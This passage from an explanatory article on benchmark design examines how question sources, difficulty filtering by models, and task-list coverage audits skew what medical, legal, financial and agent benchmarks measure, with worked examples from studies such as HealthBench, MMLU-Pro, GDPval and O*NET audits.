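| Immunisation and screening | 33 | 23% |
| Authority to prescribe subsidised medicines | 24 | 17% |
| Warning signs that need urgent care | 20 | 14% |
| Professional obligations | 13 | 9% |

Requiring a verifiable answer favours questions about rules. A billing item either applies to a consultation or does not, whereas two good doctors can disagree about how soon to refer a patient with vague symptoms. This suits a benchmark about policy, but the share of questions on each topic still reflects what one doctor chose to write. A clinic that mainly worries about missed emergencies would want far more than 20 questions on warning signs. No one recorded how many of those 20 questions concern children, so a children's hospital could not pick out the relevant ones from the records.

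A larger and more varied group of writers would reduce any one person's influence, but it would not remove the preference for questions with clear answers, which comes from the marking method and applies to every writer.

### Published cases and documents

Builders can also turn published material into questions, as Maatouk and colleagues did with telecoms standards and research papers. The mix of questions then depends on what people in the field publish. For example, doctors write case reports about unusual patients, so questions based on those reports tend to over-represent unusual cases.

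In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used case reports to build OGCaReBench, a set of 639 questions about situations that standard medical guidelines do not cover. They started with open-access articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research, and selected journals known for case reports, which gave them 53,617 reports. To find cases that were still rare, they removed reports from 2022 or earlier and those that other articles had cited more than a few times. This left 28,219, from which they drew 1,500 at random.

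GPT-5.2 then extracted the main contribution of each report, such as a new diagnostic test, and wrote a question that stops just before the doctors' decision and asks for the next step. Lee and colleagues discarded reports that only described standard treatment of a rare disease. Claude Opus 4 changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, so that a model could not answer by recognising the published case. Eight physicians in internal medicine or paediatrics rated every question and answer from 1 to 5, and only pairs rated 4 or 5 stayed in the set.

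Of the 639 questions, 284 are from internal medicine and 169 from surgery, or 71% in total. Lee and colleagues explain that doctors write more reports about surgical cases because each is unique, and that internal medicine includes many smaller disciplines. They also argue that the imbalance reflects the specialties in which the benchmark is most useful. In interviews with ten physicians, they had found that surgeons, internists and oncologists often turn to case reports, while doctors in emergency medicine and infectious diseases rarely do.

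Oncology does not fit that argument well. The interviews put it among the specialties that rely on case reports, yet it has only 12 questions, or 2% of the set. It supplied 2% of the original reports too, so the shortage existed before any filtering. Some cancer cases may be filed under internal medicine or surgery. Even so, the number of reports a specialty publishes is a poor measure of how often its doctors need one.

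The later steps changed the mix as well. Internal medicine supplied 29% of the original reports but 44% of the final questions, while surgery's share stayed at about a quarter. The citation filter, the extraction step or the reviewers could have caused this shift. The reviewers worked in internal medicine or paediatrics and may have been more willing to approve questions from familiar fields, although paediatrics' share did not grow.

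If all 11 specialties had equal weight, GPT-5.2's score without access to the reports would rise only slightly, from 56.0% to 56.9%, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's would fall from 51.2% to 46.9%. These recalculated scores are rough because six specialties have fewer than 26 questions each.

Publication also limits which cases can be collected. Doctors have little reason to write up routine patients, and Lee and colleagues point out that some rare cases appear only on platforms restricted to physicians. Their sampling frame also excluded paywalled reports. A benchmark of rare cases omits routine ones by design, so its score doesn't measure a model's accuracy in everyday clinical practice.

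Legal documents often contain no questions. Zheng and colleagues describe earlier benchmarks for legal search that instead use passages from judges' opinions as queries and the cases those judges cite as the correct results. Such a passage often summarises the rule in the cited case, so the query and the result share much of their wording. A lawyer starting from a client's story or a tenant looking for advice does not have that wording to search with.

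Zheng and colleagues built a second benchmark, Housing Statute QA, from a database of eviction laws across the United States to get closer to real questions. Legally trained researchers and students had compiled the database by answering the same kinds of questions for each jurisdiction. Zheng and colleagues left out the questions with free-text answers because these are hard to mark automatically. They kept the yes/no questions and split each multiple-choice question that could have several correct answers into one yes/no question per option.

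Turning each answer option into a separate scored question made the answers checkable, but it also meant that a question with five options counts five times as much as a simple yes/no question. The topics with the longest lists of options therefore count most, whether or not tenants ask about them often. The main set contains only the 6,853 questions for which Zheng and colleagues could identify a supporting statute. They put 9,297 others in a separate set and note that their collection of state laws was incomplete.

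### Logs of real use

Logs record what people actually asked, so using them avoids the guesswork of exam setters and experts. But the companies that hold logs rarely release them. Before publication, someone has to remove personal data, unusable queries and anything that cannot be marked.

*BizFinBench* (2025) drew on queries to iwencai, a Chinese app for investors. Financial experts identified nine common kinds of task that covered over 90% of the queries, so the benchmark left out up to a tenth of them. GPT-4o then removed incomplete or invalid queries and sorted the rest. This made the questions easier to mark, but it excluded the incomplete queries that people send and a useful assistant has to handle.

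*BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 28,860 questions from Chinese and American markets, which were filtered in three rounds. First, an algorithm grouped the queries by task, and the team removed personal and corporate data and content that broke financial regulations. Ten staff members with over five years' experience then deleted faulty or duplicate entries, but kept some typing errors and irrelevant details for realism. Finally, six senior experts checked the result. All the questions have verifiable answers, which excludes much of the open-ended advice an investor might want. The compliance check may also have removed requests that a bank would particularly like to test, such as those a model ought to refuse.

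Even when a benchmark takes its questions from real logs, its score may not reflect how often people ask each kind of question. The published average for BizFinBench.v2 weights nine tasks equally, although one has 604 questions and another has 4,497. GPT-5 scored 61.5% on this average. Weighting each task by its number of questions would give 57.9%, but that might not match real use either. Several tasks have suspiciously round numbers of questions, so their sizes may have been chosen rather than based on how often such questions appeared in the logs.

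The strongest case for usage logs in medicine is Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions that American physicians typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinical questions. In Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, practising doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each doctor was given questions from their own specialty and saw two answers at a time, without knowing which systems had written them. The most common theme in the questions was treatment and drug toxicity, and diagnosis came third. In MedQA, by contrast, Alaa and colleagues found too much diagnosis and too little treatment.

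The 620 questions are still a heavily filtered sample. They come from one week in June 2026, during which physicians submitted more than seven million queries. The selection worked as follows:

1. The team excluded queries that might identify a patient, follow-up questions within a conversation, queries in other languages than English, and requests for translation, documentation or summaries.
2. From the rest, they sampled 100 questions in each of 36 specialties, or 3,600 in total. Half contained information about a patient and half did not.
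3. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly rewrote the questions to remove identifying details.
4. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded (1.8%) and 149 completed the evaluation. Only questions that received at least one rating entered the final set, which covers 30 specialties.

Real-POCQi contains real questions, but not in the proportions in which doctors ask them. The second step replaced these proportions with an equal mix across specialties and between questions that involve a patient and those that don't. The fourth step upset that balance, because which questions remained depended partly on which doctors answered the email. The set also lacks follow-up questions, which are a natural part of using a chatbot.

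A more serious concern is that the questions came from the platform of one of the four competitors. Feng and colleagues measured each system's margin, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a margin of 24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly below zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1. They also ran the comparison on 187 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and OpenEvidence's margin was 14.1 points.

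Feng and colleagues point out that doctors may direct certain kinds of questions to a specialised tool, so the mix it receives could differ from that of an independently built test. If doctors have learned what OpenEvidence does well, its logs will contain more of those questions and fewer of the ones they take elsewhere. That would favour OpenEvidence on questions drawn from its logs, and its margin is indeed smaller on HealthBench. This is weak evidence, however, because the 10.6-point gap between the two margins is only about 1.7 standard errors, judging by the published uncertainty, and the two sets differ in other ways. OpenEvidence also remained ahead on HealthBench, so its lead does not depend entirely on its own users' questions.

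OpenEvidence also collected the data and ran the survey, following a plan agreed with the unaffiliated researchers. The team fixed the statistical analysis in advance and hid the systems' identities while carrying it out. These precautions protect the grading and analysis from favouritism, but they cannot change which questions doctors had typed into the platform.

Feng and colleagues report that another study found the opposite, with general-purpose systems outperforming specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical measures. Its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, so in each study the kind of tool that had supplied the questions performed better. The studies also differed in their graders and scoring. The other study used 12 physicians from a single institution, who scored each answer separately against a standard rubric. Its questions are not public, so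 nobody can yet tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. A direct test would be to have the same doctors grade all four systems on questions from both platforms.

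## What changes when only the hard questions are kept?

Many benchmark builders drop the questions that current models already answer correctly, because of saturation: when most models score near the maximum, the scores no longer distinguish them well. Experts wrote the 2,500 difficult academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) after models had passed 90% on MMLU. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, although developers can have reasons other than saturation for leaving one out.

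Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 benchmarks with the expected noise, and found high or very high saturation in 29. The count depends on how they calculate the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark of 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. Using the full number moved 82% of the benchmarks into a different one of the five saturation bands, but changed their order only slightly. They recommend larger test sets, regular updates and harder questions, among other measures.

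Builders can find hard questions by having a panel of models answer all the candidates. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, the builders generated 2,200 questions and gave them to four models. Human reviewers then received the 1,013 questions that at most two models had answered correctly. The four models averaged 36% on those questions, compared with at least 57% on all 2,200. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, similarly excludes questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly. People can also test each question on a model as they write it, and keep the ones the model gets wrong.

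### Filtering with one model

In the extreme case, the builder filters the questions with a single model. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If the builder keeps only the 200 questions that A failed, A scores 0% on them, while B still scores about 80%, or 160 of the 200. Two equally good models are now about 80 points apart, and filtering with B instead would have produced the same gap in A's favour. If all the questions belong to one category, the whole gap is within-category error, so reweighting the categories cannot remove it.

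Real models tend to fail the same questions, which makes the gap smaller. If B had failed 120 of the 200 questions that A failed, it would score 40%.

A's score of zero also depends on reusing the answers that were used to filter the questions. Many models give different answers when they are run again. Suppose A always answers 700 of the 1,000 questions correctly, always fails 100, and has an even chance on each of the other 200. Its first run fails about 200 questions, made up of the 100 it always fails and about 100 of the even-chance ones. If A is run again on this filtered set, it gets about half of those even-chance questions right and scores about 25%, even though it has not improved.

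Selecting questions that one model fails may have little effect on other models' scores. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot errors in medical reasoning, has a hard subset of 700 samples. One condition for inclusion was that GPT-4o-mini had failed the original medical question in all eight attempts. Nine other models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full set of 6,500. *MedPRMBench* calls the subset a "model-dependent stress test". The comparison is inexact because GPT-4o-mini answered the medical questions while the nine models looked for errors in the reasoning, and because samples in the subset had to meet three other conditions.

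The classic study of adversarial filtering, which removes the questions that a chosen model finds easy, is by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They tried 18 language models of the time as the filter on four datasets. Their procedure, an adapted version of an algorithm called AFLite, worked in rounds:

1. Partly train the filter model on the task, and record its internal representation of each question.
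2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the training questions, using those representations.
3. Remove the test questions that most of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat until a round finds few easy questions left to remove.

On MNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, while guessing gives about 33%. Nearly every model fell in the ranking when the filter shared its base model. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter. Phang and colleagues partly attribute this to noise, because a few questions can move a model several places when all the scores are close together.

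The filter also tended to keep questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and the stronger the filter model, the less they agreed about the questions that remained. Some of these questions may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong label.

Keeping only the questions a model fails can raise the share of faulty ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong entry in the answer key, and a good model answers all 30 correctly but is marked wrong. If the model fails 200 questions in total and only those are kept, the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 15%. In FinExam-10K, most of the questions classed as hard lacked information needed to answer them. For ARCH-B, questions that all four models missed were treated as possibly invalid, and the filtered pool was reviewed by hand.

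### Filtering with a panel

Using a panel of models to filter questions reduces the penalty for those models but does not remove it. ARCH-B removes a question when at least three of its four panel models answer it correctly, so one model's vote matters only when exactly two of the others are right. In those cases, the question stays in the pool only if the model fails it, so the model gets no credit for correct answers that decide the vote. Li proves that, under any threshold rule of this kind, a model cannot score higher with its own vote than it would if an outside model voted in its place, provided it is scored on the same answers it used to vote.

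Li measured the penalty for panel members by drawing random panels of models from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

When Li scored the BigCodeBench models on answers to a differently worded prompt, which had not been used in the vote, about a third of the penalty remained. As in model A's second run, some of the failures that kept a question in the set were bad luck, and others were real weaknesses that recurred.

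Models related to those on the panel can also score lower. When four of eight panel members came from the same line, such as Qwen, other models in that line scored 0.66 points lower, relative to comparable models, than they would have with a more varied panel. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, used open-weight models to filter questions so that the proprietary models it evaluated would not take part in the selection. This avoids the direct penalty, but an evaluated model could still be at a small disadvantage if a closely related model was used for filtering.

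Four of the eight models on MMLU-Pro's filtering panel came from the Llama 2 line. Li had results for five of the eight and found that they lost 1.68 points more than comparable models outside the panel on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points more, while Yi-6B did about a point better than its comparison group. A later review removed further questions, so the panel may not account for the whole difference.

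The same data suggest that filtering barely changed the order of the stronger models. Li compared the five panel models and 70 systems that took no part in the filtering. Among the 35 of these that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than would be expected if questions were removed at random. Most of the changes in order involved weaker systems that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, or models derived from Llama 2.

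### Hard questions are about different subjects

Filtering by difficulty also changes what a benchmark covers. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warned that adversarial filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the task requires but the filter model has already mastered. In a specialised field, those skills may make up much of the daily work.

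*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how difficulty varies with subject. It labels 900 of its 2,500 Chinese medical cases as low difficulty, 800 as medium and 800 as high. The table shows some of the tasks and specialties that are over-represented at the low or high level. A case can involve several tasks.

| Task or specialty | Share of all cases | Over-represented at | Share at that level |
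|---|---|---|---|
| Patient education | 13.8% | Low | 30.4% |
| Information extraction | 11.0% | Low | 18.1% |
| Surgery and orthopaedics | 18.9% | Low | 22.7% |
| Medication instructions | 19.0% | High | 35.9% |
| Evidence retrieval | 17.2% | High | 26.8% |
| Neurology and psychiatry | 10.2% | High | 21.6% |

Keeping only the high-difficulty cases would double the share of neurology and psychiatry. Patient education would fall from 14% to at most 9%, because about 274 of its 346 cases are low-difficulty. A hospital that wants a model to explain conditions to patients would learn little from the remaining cases.

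The full benchmark had already been filtered by difficulty. Experts graded answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluded cases on which the combined score was above 50%. The difficulty labels cover only the remaining cases, so they do not show which subjects the excluded cases came from. If the excluded cases resembled the low-difficulty ones, patient education lost the most.

Public access has the opposite effect, because anyone can download the 900 low-difficulty cases but researchers have to apply for the rest. An answer earns credit on the main score only if it meets at least 10 of 30 criteria. The 11 models tested averaged 28.5% on the low-difficulty cases and 18.0% on the high-difficulty ones. The average across all three levels is about 24%, so a result on the public cases will tend to look better than one on the whole benchmark.

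Builders can protect the balance between subjects by filtering within each one. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, has a hard version with the 400 most difficult questions from each of 13 tasks, so every task has an equal share, whatever its difficulty. But the questions within each task are still atypical, and the ranking formula places those that models fail most often highest. A question marked right or wrong gets a difficulty of 1 if all 14 screening models failed it and about 0.63 if half succeeded. Any broken questions are therefore likely to rank near the top.

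### Questions that separate models best

Instead of looking for failures, a builder can look for questions that distinguish better models from worse ones. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human testing, offers a way to measure this. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A question's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Its discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance rises around that point. The question contributes *a*²P(1 − P) to an estimate of the model's ability, where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is greatest when P is 50%. At 99%, a question with the same discrimination contributes about a twenty-fifth as much, so easy questions add little to a comparison of strong models. The formula has no term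 for subject matter, so a set chosen with it can lose whole topics unless the builder also controls for topic.

Benchmark compression uses these ideas to save money. In their work on tinyBenchmarks, Polo and colleagues (2024) found that about a hundred well-chosen questions could reproduce a full benchmark's scores and rankings. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) points out that researchers validated such methods under fixed test settings, and examines what happens when the settings change.

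Parupudi gave 3,679 four-option questions from four general benchmarks to 12 open-weight models, under 26 combinations of settings. The settings varied the order of the options, the prompt format, and whether the evaluator used the model's written answer or the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. A question counted as fragile for a model that got it right under some settings and wrong under others. Fragility was very common, and one model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%.

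The questions that best separated the models also tended to be more sensitive to settings. The correlation between discrimination and fragility was 0.28 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.30). On average, the 100 most discriminating questions were fragile for 96% of the models, compared with 85% for the whole set. This is likely because a question separates models well when some of them have a nearly even chance of answering correctly, and a small change in settings can then change their answers.

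The choice of settings also affected which model came first. On the full set, four models ranked first under at least one combination of settings. The average rose to 5.1 models with 100 random questions and to 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating questions. Most of the extra instability came from having fewer questions, and the rest came from choosing discriminating ones.

The correlation is modest and probably partly built in, because a question that every model answers correctly under all settings can be neither discriminating nor fragile. With only 12 models, many questions tied on discrimination, and tie-breaking decided 64 of the top 100 places. The results come from general multiple-choice questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they may not apply to rubric-graded medical cases or to the leading models. Anyone who shortens a specialised benchmark can check whether the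 results apply to it by running the short version under several settings.

### Reporting a hard subset separately

The main argument for keeping only hard questions is that strong models differ little on easier ones. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about legal and other rules, has a separate hard set for this reason and because running thousands of questions is expensive.

Dropping easy questions widens the gap between two models' scores but hardly changes the evidence that one is better. Suppose two models both answer 800 easy questions correctly, and on 200 hard ones the first gets 60% and the second 50%. Their overall scores are 92% and 90%. On the hard questions alone, the gap grows from two points to ten, but the first model still has only 20 more correct answers. To gain evidence, the builder has to replace the easy questions with new hard ones. With 1,000 hard questions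 and the same ten-point gap, the lead would be about 2.2 times as large relative to the noise.

HealthBench is a real example. OpenAI's benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, and 1,000 of those that leading models found especially difficult form a subset called HealthBench Hard. OpenAI published scores on both:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% |
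| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 64.1% | 40.3% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5-main | 54.3% | 25.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. The gap between the top two is 1.9 times as large on the hard subset (5.9 points, up from 3.1), but the noise is about 2.2 times as large with 1,000 conversations as with 5,000, if individual scores vary to a similar degree. The hard subset therefore separates these two models better than 1,000 random conversations would, but no better than the full set. It also can't distinguish GPT-4o from weaker models, because GPT-4o already scores at or near the minimum.

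Publishing both scores lets readers choose the one that suits their question. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an evaluation of a medical assistant, used only the hard subset, partly to reduce computing costs and partly because of its relevance to high-stakes situations. But easy questions can also have high stakes. A patient with textbook symptoms of a heart attack may be an easy case for a model, yet a mistake could be fatal.

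The full HealthBench is also skewed towards difficult conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes OpenAI as stating that the original conversations "were selected for difficulty". GPT-5-thinking's 67.2% is therefore a score on difficult conversations and its 46.2% a score on the hardest of them, so neither estimates how well the model handles an ordinary health question.

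The same caution applies to HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of work that clinicians bring to a chatbot. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI used stratified sampling to reduce 15,079 conversations to 525, or 3.5%. The selection spans many specialties and includes red-teaming cases, in which someone deliberately tries to make the model fail. Cruz and Rey-Blanco call the chosen cases "high-signal" and the design "deliberately adversarial", but it is unclear how much the selection depended on whether models failed. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, and physicians' written answers scored 43.7%. Because of how OpenAI chose the cases, neither score represents the quality of everyday clinical advice.

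Readers can judge a hard subset better if they know how the builders made it. Li recommends publishing the names and families of the panel models, the exact rule for keeping questions (including how it treats ties), and each model's answers to every question. Results for panel models and others in their families should also appear separately. If the builders also keep the removed questions and state how many there were, a reader can test models on a random sample of them and estimate a score for the original pool.

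## How is coverage checked against a list of a profession's tasks?

Testing models on the removed questions shows what a filter took out of the original pool, but that pool may have missed much of the field. Checking this requires a list of the tasks that people in the field do. Licensing bodies have built exams from such lists for decades, and some benchmark builders now do the same. Other researchers match each question in a finished benchmark to tasks on an existing list. Where no list exists, an auditor has to look for gaps in coverage using only the text of the questions.

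### Job analysis and blueprints

A licensing body starts with a job analysis. Practitioners list the tasks in their job, and a larger group of practitioners rates each task, typically for how often they do it and how important it is. The body turns the ratings into a blueprint, a table that sets the share of questions on each topic, and experts write questions to fill it.

In an invented example, pharmacists give each of four areas of their work two ratings from 1 to 5. The examiners multiply each area's two ratings to set its share of a 200-question exam.

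| Area of work | Frequency | Importance | Product | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensing prescriptions | 5 | 4 | 20 | 40% | 80 |
| Advising patients | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32% | 64 |
| Managing stock | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18% | 36 |
| Handling severe drug reactions | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 20 |

If the examiners added the ratings instead of multiplying them, 21% of the questions would cover severe reactions, because multiplying gives rare tasks less weight. A blueprint therefore still depends on someone's judgement about the target mix, but it records that judgement so other people can dispute it.

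In 1975, the American psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple check on the questions themselves. A panel of people who do the job decides whether the knowledge behind each question is essential to the job, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If *n* of the *N* panellists choose "essential", the question's content validity ratio (CVR) is

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone chooses "essential", 0 if exactly half do, and negative if fewer than half do. If nine of ten pharmacists rate a question on dangerous drug combinations essential, its ratio is (9 − 5)/5, or 0.8. If only three rate a question on the history of aspirin essential, its ratio is −0.4, and the examiners would probably drop the question.

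Small panels need to be nearly unanimous, because some agreement arises by chance. If ten panellists tossed coins to decide, eight or more would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. With 40 panellists, 26 or more would choose it only about 4% of the time, so even a ratio of 0.3 would rarely arise by chance.

The panel rates one question at a time, so the ratio cannot show that a topic is missing. An exam with 200 excellent questions on drug combinations and none on advising patients could have a ratio near 1 for every question, and the gap would be found only by comparing the exam with the blueprint.

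Even an exam blueprint that works well for people may not suit a language model, because examiners leave out abilities they can assume in a human candidate, such as noticing that half a prescription is missing.

### Task lists in benchmarks

*MedHELM* (2025), a suite of medical benchmarks, is based on a three-level list of tasks that clinicians checked. For example, the category "clinical decision support" contains the subcategory "supporting diagnostic decisions", which includes the task of generating a list of possible diagnoses. Some earlier collections grouped datasets without asking clinicians, or put very different skills under the single label "generation".

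The list ensures that every benchmark in the suite corresponds to a real medical activity. Several tasks in a subcategory can still lack a benchmark even when the subcategory has one. The list also doesn't show how typical the questions are, which requires an audit against medical practice.

OpenAI used a task list to choose occupations as well as questions for *GDPval*, a benchmark of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and in each it looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labelled each task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers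 together earn $3 trillion a year.

Experts with an average of 14 years in these occupations then turned their own past work into tasks and matched each one to the O\*NET list for their occupation. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation.

GDPval's full set represents occupations equally, regardless of how many people work in each. Under the 60% rule, up to 40% of an included occupation's weighted tasks can be physical, and GDPval contains none of those tasks. It also leaves out work that involves communicating with other people, using proprietary software or handling personal data. A model flagged submissions that looked like only a few minutes' work, although the experts made the final decision. Half of the tasks in the full set take a professional at least four hours, so the small jobs that fill much of an office day are probably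 under-represented.

Experts gave the tasks an average of 4.4 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation. Like Lawshe's ratio, this rating applies only to tasks that are already in the set. To look for gaps, Patwardhan and colleagues counted how much of O\*NET the 220 published tasks cover:

| Level of detail | Entries in the list | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71.4% |
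| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63.4% |
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14.1% |

O\*NET lists about 18,800 tasks in total, so the 1,470 are presumably the tasks for the 44 occupations. The same 220 tasks cover nearly two-thirds of the list at one level of detail and a seventh at another.

Broad labels can inflate a coverage figure. *BizCompass* (2026), a business benchmark, collected the O\*NET tasks of 126 occupations, grouped them into roles such as trading and consulting, and calculated what share of each role's tasks matched at least one of the benchmark's representative tasks. In one role, a single label, "risk management", matched about 75% of the tasks. A label that broad is too vague to show that the benchmark has a question on any particular part of the job, though the paper treats the results as evidence of broad coverage.

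In a narrow field, there may be too few experts to write questions for a whole blueprint. In *SDBench*, Guo, Kai and colleagues (2025) offer a survey-based framework that generates test questions with less expert labour and is meant to distribute them uniformly. They used it to build BridgeBench, a benchmark on bridge engineering. A uniform spread helps avoid topics with no questions, but a bridge inspector's work is unlikely to divide evenly among the topics.

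### Scenario grids

The same task can be easy or hard depending on who needs help and where. Builders can plan for this with a scenario grid, which crosses each task with each type of user and each setting. In this invented medical benchmark, every task has 40 questions and so does every type of user:

| | Doctor | Nurse | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a diagnosis | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Check a drug dose | 0 | 40 | 0 |
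| Plan follow-up care | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Six of the nine combinations of task and audience are empty. A model might explain diagnoses well to doctors but confuse patients, and its score on this benchmark would not show the difference. Adding three settings (a hospital, a local clinic and the patient's home) makes 27 combinations. If all the doctors' questions were set in the hospital, all the nurses' in the clinic and all the patients' at home, each setting would also have 40 questions, but 24 of the 27 combinations would be empty.

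The number of questions needed to cover every combination of task, user and setting grows quickly. Ten tasks, four types of user and five settings make 200 combinations, or 6,000 questions at 30 per combination. Software testers face the same problem and often settle for covering every pair. Here, 50 well-chosen combinations can include every task with every user, every task with every setting, and every user with every setting, for a total of 1,500 questions. This can still miss a weakness that appears only with one particular combination of task, user and setting. Some combinations also make no sense, such as a patient writing a prescription, so experts should remove those before anyone counts gaps.

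### Tagging questions onto O\*NET

An auditor can also match the questions in finished benchmarks to an existing task list. For work in general, that list is usually O\*NET. Version 30.2 has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of how AI affects jobs. O\*NET links each task to broader work activities, so an auditor can measure coverage at several levels. It also labels tasks as core or supplementary and records how often workers do them, according to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026). These details let an auditor give more weight to the main parts of a job.

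Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used O\*NET to audit benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out work in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The audit, published in March 2026, worked as follows:

1. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. Each benchmark had to use an interactive environment and include at least some tasks related to real work.
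2. They arranged O\*NET as two trees. The domain tree divides work into 23 job families, such as management or law, and then into occupations and tasks. The skill tree has 41 work activities, such as getting information, grouped under nine headings and then four.
3. They drew tasks from large benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks.
4. They gave GPT-5 each task's instructions together with the trees, and asked for every branch that applied.
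5. They calculated coverage as the percentage of branches with at least one match.
6. They compared the number of matches in each family with official figures on employment and pay.

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked these tags. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 examples, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples per benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% and 93%. They judged whether each example's tags were all correct, all wrong, incomplete or partly superfluous. Because they were grading GPT-5's tags, they may have agreed more often than if they had tagged the examples themselves. They knew O\*NET but may not have known the occupations.

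Some disagreements about which family a task belongs to have no right answer. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could belong to the media family because of its subject or to computing because it requires programming.

A coverage figure that counts a branch as covered after a single match can be unreliable even when agreement is high. The audit produced about 19,000 domain matches. If one in a hundred were wrong, there would be about 190 errors, and any one of them could make an empty job family look covered. Missed tags would make coverage look lower than it is.

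Two teams tagged GDPval's 220 published tasks by work activity, which allows a rough comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues found 26 of the 41 activities in the tasks, and Wang and colleagues found 24, though they may not have found the same ones.

Tagging whole benchmarks is much less precise than tagging individual questions. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) tagged 452 public benchmarks and found that they covered 24 of the 41 activities; the rest were physical and managerial. Its list for "assisting and caring for others" includes HealthBench, which fits, but also a translation test and WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

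### What 43 agent benchmarks cover

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. Wang and colleagues define coverage as a share of all the paths in a tree, which in the domain tree run down to thousands of individual tasks. The published percentages do not fit that definition. The domain figures, for single benchmarks and for the whole set, are all multiples of 1/23 (56.5% is 13/23). The skill figures are multiples of 1/41 (85.4% is 35/41), except for three benchmarks, at 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%. Those three figures are ninths, so they probably refer to the nine headings.

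The domain result therefore appears to mean that 13 of 23 job families had at least one matching task, and 13 tasks could be enough to produce that result. It doesn't measure how much of the work in those families the benchmarks test. GDPval alone has matching tasks in 11 families, and the other 42 benchmarks add only two.

The number of matches in each family is more informative. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, gives figures from its chart:

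| Job family | Matches | Share of all matches | American workers | Matches per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 45% | 5.2 million | 1,660 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 17% | 18.2 million | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 3.5% | 11.0 million | 61 |

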